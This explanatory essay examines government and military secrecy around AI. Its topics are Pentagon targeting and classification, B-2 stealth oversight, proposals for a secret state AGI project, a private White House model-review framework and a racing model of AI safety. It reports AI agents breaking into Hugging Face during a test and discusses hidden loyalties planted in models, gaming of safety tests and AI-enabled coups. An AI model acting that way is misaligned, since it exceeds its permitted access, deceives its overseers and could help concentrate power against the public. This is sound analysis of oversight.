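That case concerned a strike, and the reporters didn't need a secret manual to investigate it. Outsiders can contribute to doctrine in a different way. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a 2016 manual on target selection, in which the Joint Chiefs admitted that careless work could have "negative strategic repercussions". Lawyers, former officers and engineers who know the rules can compare them with what happens in a war and point out what is missing. One obvious gap in the new manual is that it calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September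 warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks. They could have made more specific criticisms if they had been able to read the current manual.

Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, because people will eventually discover the method and public testing exposes its flaws. Armed forces can't follow this rule completely, since a drone's recognition software is harder to replace than a key, but they can separate policy from technical settings. The case for secrecy is strong for a setting such as the confidence score at which a machine identifies a tank, because the enemy could exploit it. The case is weak for a policy such as whether a machine may start an attack without a person's approval, which citizens have good reason to debate. The published quotations from the manual's AI chapter are nearly all policy.

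### Using AI to decide what is secret

The Pentagon itself thinks it classifies too much. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot programme in which AI will help manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). It will start small within six months, using a set of Air Force tools called the Automated Classification Management Environment. Feinberg said outdated procedures cause incorrect classifications, trap useful data and erode public trust by delaying releases. Like the targeting manual and a March policy memo on Maven, his order reached the public because reporters saw a copy.

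Hundreds of designated officials now make the original decisions about what is secret. The Air Force told potential contractors in August that these officials work with old software, make many errors and often over-classify. The Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At two minutes a page, reviewing it would take about 4.7 million hours, or a year's work for some 2,600 people. If the pilot succeeds, the AI system is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original classification decisions in the department.

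Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could correct mistaken labels and get information to allies faster. But he thinks software could also misclassify information faster than people do. An adversary might steal newly shared files from an ally with weaker security, or combine harmless pieces of information to work out something sensitive. Even if the software wrongly released only one page in 1,000, it would release 140,000 pages from the backlog by mistake.

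Wrongly withholding a page would attract less attention than leaking one, because nobody outside the government notices a page that stays secret. If 50 of 1,000 pages were sensitive, software scored only on preventing leaks would get a perfect score by marking all 1,000 secret, needlessly hiding 950. Training it to match past human decisions wouldn't solve this. If officials had marked 300 of those pages secret, including the 50 sensitive ones, software that copied them perfectly would still needlessly hide 250. The Pentagon would need independent reviewers to check samples of both the pages it releases and the pages it withholds.

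The pilot could also give one of Deeks's black boxes influence over the other, since an AI system whose reasoning is hard to follow would help decide what the public may know. The Pentagon didn't immediately tell Lawrence which AI models it would use. Faster declassification might do little to make public a document like *Joint Targeting*, which is already unclassified and which the Joint Staff could publish without AI.

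## The stealth bomber, and proposals for a secret state project to build general AI

The US Air Force developed the B-2, America's first stealth bomber, so secretly that only eight members of Congress knew about the early work on stealth (Collier, 2026, *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*). Since 2024, some people have proposed that the US government build general AI in a national project, at least partly in secret. The fight over the B-2 shows how Congress might oversee such a project, though a general AI system would be much harder to oversee than a bomber.

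### What the Air Force hid

Stealth technology began with an openly published idea. The Soviet engineer Pyotr Ufimtsev had worked out how edges scatter radar waves, but the Soviet military showed no interest in using his theory for aircraft. Engineers at Northrop, which later built the B-2, read his work in translation and used it to calculate which shapes would send radar waves away from the receiver. Northrop's early research was also unclassified, but in 1977 the Pentagon put stealth under very tight secrecy. People who favour secrecy about AI can point to this history, because Soviet openness helped the United States build a bomber that could evade Soviet radar.

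In 1980 the Pentagon announced that it was developing stealth aircraft, but it kept the bomber's shape, materials and cost secret. The shape could have helped an enemy work out how to detect the plane. The bomber project became a "special access programme", which limits information more strictly than a top-secret label. Maroni (1989) explains in *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget*, a briefing for Congress, that nobody gets access because of rank or job title alone.

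### The fight over the cost

Senator John Glenn, a former astronaut and military pilot, warned Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger that hiding the B-2's cost was "eroding congressional support for the program". The House Armed Services Committee calculated that funding for secret programmes had grown eightfold between 1981 and 1986. In 1986 the committee's leaders from both parties, Les Aspin and Bill Dickinson, argued that the Pentagon could declassify 70% of the money in special access programmes without harming security.

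The Pentagon replied that even a budget total can help an enemy, for example by revealing that the United States is spending heavily on lasers or sonar. Maroni thought this argument might be valid for programmes whose existence was secret, but less so for the B-2, which everyone knew about. Weinberger released some figures. In December 1987 Congress required regular cost reports on the B-2 and two other secret weapons, and a year later the Air Force put the price at $516 million per plane.

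GAO's *Status of the B-2 Bomber Program* (1990) found that cost estimates had been rising since 1981. Manufacturing had started before the design was complete, and planners had underestimated the cost of materials. At the time of the report, the Air Force wanted 133 planes and had done 1% of its planned flight tests. It eventually got about 20, at a total cost of $44.7 billion, more than $2.2 billion each.

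Each plane cost that much partly because the order was smaller. At the 1989 estimate of $532 million each, 133 planes would have cost about $71 billion. The Air Force got about 15% of the planes for roughly 63% of that money, because designing a bomber and equipping a factory cost about the same however many planes are built.

Secrecy also didn't obviously cause the overruns. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) found similar cost growth, delays and performance problems in secret and ordinary programmes. But because of secrecy, the public argument about whether the bomber was worth buying began only after the factory had started building it.

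### The reporting rules that followed

The 1987 law also covered secret programmes in general, and its rules became a permanent statute, *Special access programs*, in the U.S. Code. Each March the defence secretary had to tell the congressional defence committees, which handle military policy and spending, the total funding needed for special access programmes, and describe each programme and its main milestones. Under the statute, a new programme can't start until 30 days after these committees are notified.

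According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), members of the defence committees can learn about every special access programme except a few "waived" ones that the Pentagon considers extremely sensitive. The Pentagon can limit briefings on those to the senior member of each party on each committee, about as few people as first knew about stealth.

Collier writes that the reporting requirements are still law, but according to a note in the U.S. Code, the duty to send the annual report ended on 31 December 2021. Unless Congress has since renewed it, the 30-day notice is the main rule left.

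### Whether lawmakers learned enough

Before the new rules, the Pentagon could not say how many special access programmes it had, according to GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1988). The House committee said that security inspectors had never visited about a quarter of contractors' special access operations.

Oversight then improved, though unevenly. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) found that the Air Force and Navy still weren't fully following the Pentagon's internal reporting rules. By 1992 the auditors thought Congress was getting adequate information, but the Pentagon still monitored secret programmes less well than ordinary ones. GAO's *B-2 Bomber* (1993) found that a cost report on the plane lacked information that Congress had required. The Pentagon disagreed and didn't revise the report.

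Congress as a whole learned enough about the B-2 to decide whether to keep paying for it. By 1989 any member could ask for secret data on the plane. The end of the Cold War also weakened the case for the B-2, so disclosure alone doesn't explain the smaller order.

For other secret programmes, most lawmakers had to trust a few colleagues. The Pentagon had the final say on who got access, and no committee staff member could see everything. Some staff with access said they examined secret programmes more carefully than ordinary ones, but nobody outside the process could check this. It was also hard for insiders to raise the alarm. Aftergood (2011) reports that in the last days of 2010 the Air Force forbade its employees and contractors to brief members of Congress on these programmes without approval.

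The public learned much less. It found out the price and eventually saw the plane, but had little way to judge how well stealth worked until the B-2 flew in the 1999 Kosovo war.

### The case for a state AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The new programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The government would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts and priority for supplies. The commission offered little analysis of why this would work better than leaving the companies to compete, and it didn't say how much of the programme should be secret.

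Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI might do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and that millions of copies could then quickly develop something far more capable than any person. He argued that the country that built it first would have an overwhelming military advantage, that start-ups couldn't keep their models safe from Chinese spies, and that a chief executive shouldn't command such a weapon. He therefore expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, with the leading researchers working in a secure facility and the companies acting much like defence contractors.

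His strongest argument is about theft. A company that spends billions on a model gains little from its lead if a rival state copies the model, and governments have far more experience stopping spies than companies do. His argument about command is less certain because, as in the Anthropic dispute, voters can hold elected leaders accountable only for the uses they hear about.

### The threat of sabotage

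Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected to an American Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that China would try to stop a rival from gaining permanent dominance. It could hack the project, corrupt its training runs or, in an extreme case, attack its data centres. The project would also be hard to hide, because its data centres would need enormous amounts of power and give off heat that satellites can detect. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

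This is a good reason to doubt that secrecy would protect the project, but if China feared American superintelligence enough to attack a government laboratory, it might attack a private company such as OpenAI for the same reason. The main question is whether Beijing would find a declared state project more threatening than a commercial race, and there is no direct evidence on that. Deterrence also requires each side to know when the other is close to a breakthrough, and a country that misjudges this could start a war over an ordinary data centre.

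### What Washington has done since

No American state project to build AGI is publicly known. In June 2026 a Republican congressman proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have the Pentagon study one. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) calls only for an assessment of "a centralized, highly secure, Department-led project", including its chain of command, location and defences against Chinese espionage. The Pentagon would also consider borrowing from the rules that protect nuclear secrets.

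Two other federal efforts are less like a Manhattan Project than their names suggest. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads, uses AI to speed up scientific research in 278 projects, with more than $5 billion from federal agencies. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI and its dealings with companies and other groups. His post, which appears in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), doesn't mention building a model. It puts the force under four officials, including the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's technology chief, who report to Trump and his chief of staff.

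Training models on military secrets would bring the government and the companies closer together. Models on classified networks can already read secret files to answer questions. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that the Pentagon has also discussed letting companies such as OpenAI and xAI train special versions on classified data. The training would happen in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with clearance. The Pentagon planned to start with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

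A model that only reads a file doesn't keep it after the task, but training on the file changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. This could make the model much better at recognising, say, a foreign radar that rarely appears in public sources. But it might also reveal part of a surveillance report to someone cleared only for supply records. The Pentagon can restrict access to a file, but it would struggle to find and remove everything the model had learned from it. Outside researchers, who regularly find faults in public models, couldn't test the secret version.

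### Undisclosed safety work with the companies

On 4 August 2026 the White House showed a handful of companies a finished framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials told the companies they wouldn't publish the framework, though they planned a public event to promote it. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described the work as secret safety measures. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

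*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the best account of the framework's contents, based on people familiar with the process and other press reports. Developers can volunteer a model for review for up to 30 days before release. The government keeps it in a high-security environment, apparently with limits on access even for the developer's own staff. The framework covers "closed" models, which customers can use but not download, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said it didn't clearly define either condition. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests used may be classified.

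The government has a reasonable case for keeping some of this private. Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on new hacking abilities. Publishing a list of the attacks the government tests for could help hackers, and developers who knew the exact questions could train their models to pass.

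That doesn't justify hiding which models need review or what happens if one fails. A company can't easily volunteer for a process it hasn't been shown or read about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that groups on the left and right want the framework published, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to give the job of reviewing models to civilian officials, says it should be done where people can see and question it.

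The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders didn't know, including who had access to it. In November it emerged that a White House office had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report to it informally (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). On 3 December, companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House did not say whether the public would see the auditors' findings.

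### How knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

Secrecy between competitors can sometimes make a race safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show this with a simple mathematical model, in which teams race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skipping safety work. It has four main quantities besides the number of teams, n:

- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ.
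- **The importance of capability (µ)** is high when skill decides the race and low when cutting corners does.
- **Safety (s)** is each team's choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

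Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, and both teams know these numbers. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.9, it scores 0.5. The weaker team can beat that by choosing a safety level just under 0.5, and it has an incentive to do so because losing is worth nothing to it. The stronger team therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.4, where its rival can't win even with no precautions. This leaves a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

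Now suppose neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and µ is 2. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning with a successful AI. If one team cut its safety to 0.9, it would win about 55% of the time, but its chance of winning with a successful AI would fall to about 49%. Neither team gains by reducing safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

The table gives the average risk for two teams under the paper's formulas.

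| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Knowing nothing is never worse than the alternatives. But teams usually know something about themselves, so comparing the last two rows is more practical. When skill matters a lot, learning a rival's capability makes disaster more likely, because even a very good team will cut corners if it sees a competitor close behind. When skill matters little and the rivals aren't bitter enemies, learning it makes disaster less likely, because a team that sees it has a clear lead can take more precautions. With two teams and e = 0.5, the effect reverses at a µ of about 1.7. With e = 1, learning the rival's capability never reduces the risk, and increases it whenever µ is above 1.

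The model also offers some support for a state project. With an enmity (e) of 1 and µ = 2, five teams that know each other's capabilities face a 67% risk, compared with 42% for two. Merging four American companies into one project that competes with one Chinese team would therefore reduce the risk. But most of that benefit could disappear if the merger made the two countries more hostile, because five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 45% risk, only slightly more than two teams with an enmity of 1.

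### What the racing model leaves out

The information in this model is about capability, and only the competing teams have it. The model does not include the public, Congress or safety research that could be shared. It can therefore support hiding how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough, but not hiding accidents, spending or the chain of command from lawmakers. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which matters because lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model.

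Nick Bostrom, one of the three, later distinguished between kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought sharing safety techniques and a project's goals was probably good now and in the long run. Sharing source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could tighten the race near the end, so that no team could adopt a safety measure that slowed it down without falling behind. But he also thought openness could make it less likely that one small group would control the technology. A state project could follow much of this advice by publishing how it tests and restrains its models while keeping the models secret.

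### How secret AI could help a small group seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the danger of too few people having access to advanced AI. People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom refuse or reveal the plan. AI that can do their jobs would remove that obstacle.

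Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 82%. These numbers are invented, but they show how replacing staff with software makes a plot easier to keep secret, even if the remaining people are no more loyal.

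Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a few people take power illegally. Leaders could build systems that are openly loyal to them, such as robot soldiers that follow any order from a president. A developer could hide a loyalty inside a model that others then install throughout the government. Or a few people could have exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Secrecy makes the last two easier, because outsiders can't inspect the model and may not know it exists. The paper's proposed remedies include independent audits for hidden loyalties, access for several branches of government, and models that refuse to help anyone take power illegally.

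Their argument depends on AI becoming much more capable and reliable than it is today, and a coup would still require control of buildings and weapons. A private company could pose the same danger, and a government project with strong internal checks might be safer than a company with weak ones. But those checks would need to be somewhat independent of the people in charge. The White House's informal channel into the Commerce Department's safety centre is a small concern by comparison, and there is no evidence that anyone plans to misuse it. Still, it weakens the kind of separation that the remedies rely on.

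### Where the bomber comparison fails

A spy who stole the B-2's plans would still have needed years, a factory and special materials to build one, but a thief who copies a model's weights already has the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The thief would need powerful computers to run it, but not the enormous ones used to train it. Keeping the weights secret is therefore even more important than keeping the bomber's shape secret was, and a single failure does more harm.

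The B-2 is also useful for very little except bombing. An official could not have used one to watch political opponents or write propaganda. A general model could do both and also plan supply routes, and changing its job may take only a new instruction. Congress knew roughly what it was approving when it approved the bomber, but it would have to keep asking what people were using a general model for.

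A parked bomber stays where it is, but AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A secret AI project could therefore harm outsiders before anyone decided to use its AI, and the victims might not know where the attack came from.

Congress's strongest power over the B-2 was its control of the money, since Northrop couldn't build bombers without it. AI companies raise most of their own funds and sell to civilian customers. If the government reviewed or borrowed their models, it might spend too little for lawmakers to learn much from the budget. The special access rules apply to secret Pentagon programmes, so they would not automatically cover a voluntary arrangement between the White House and private firms.

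The bomber first appeared in public about nine years after the programme began, so a report every March was frequent enough to track its progress. But under the August framework, as Nolan describes it, officials get at most 30 days with a model before its release.
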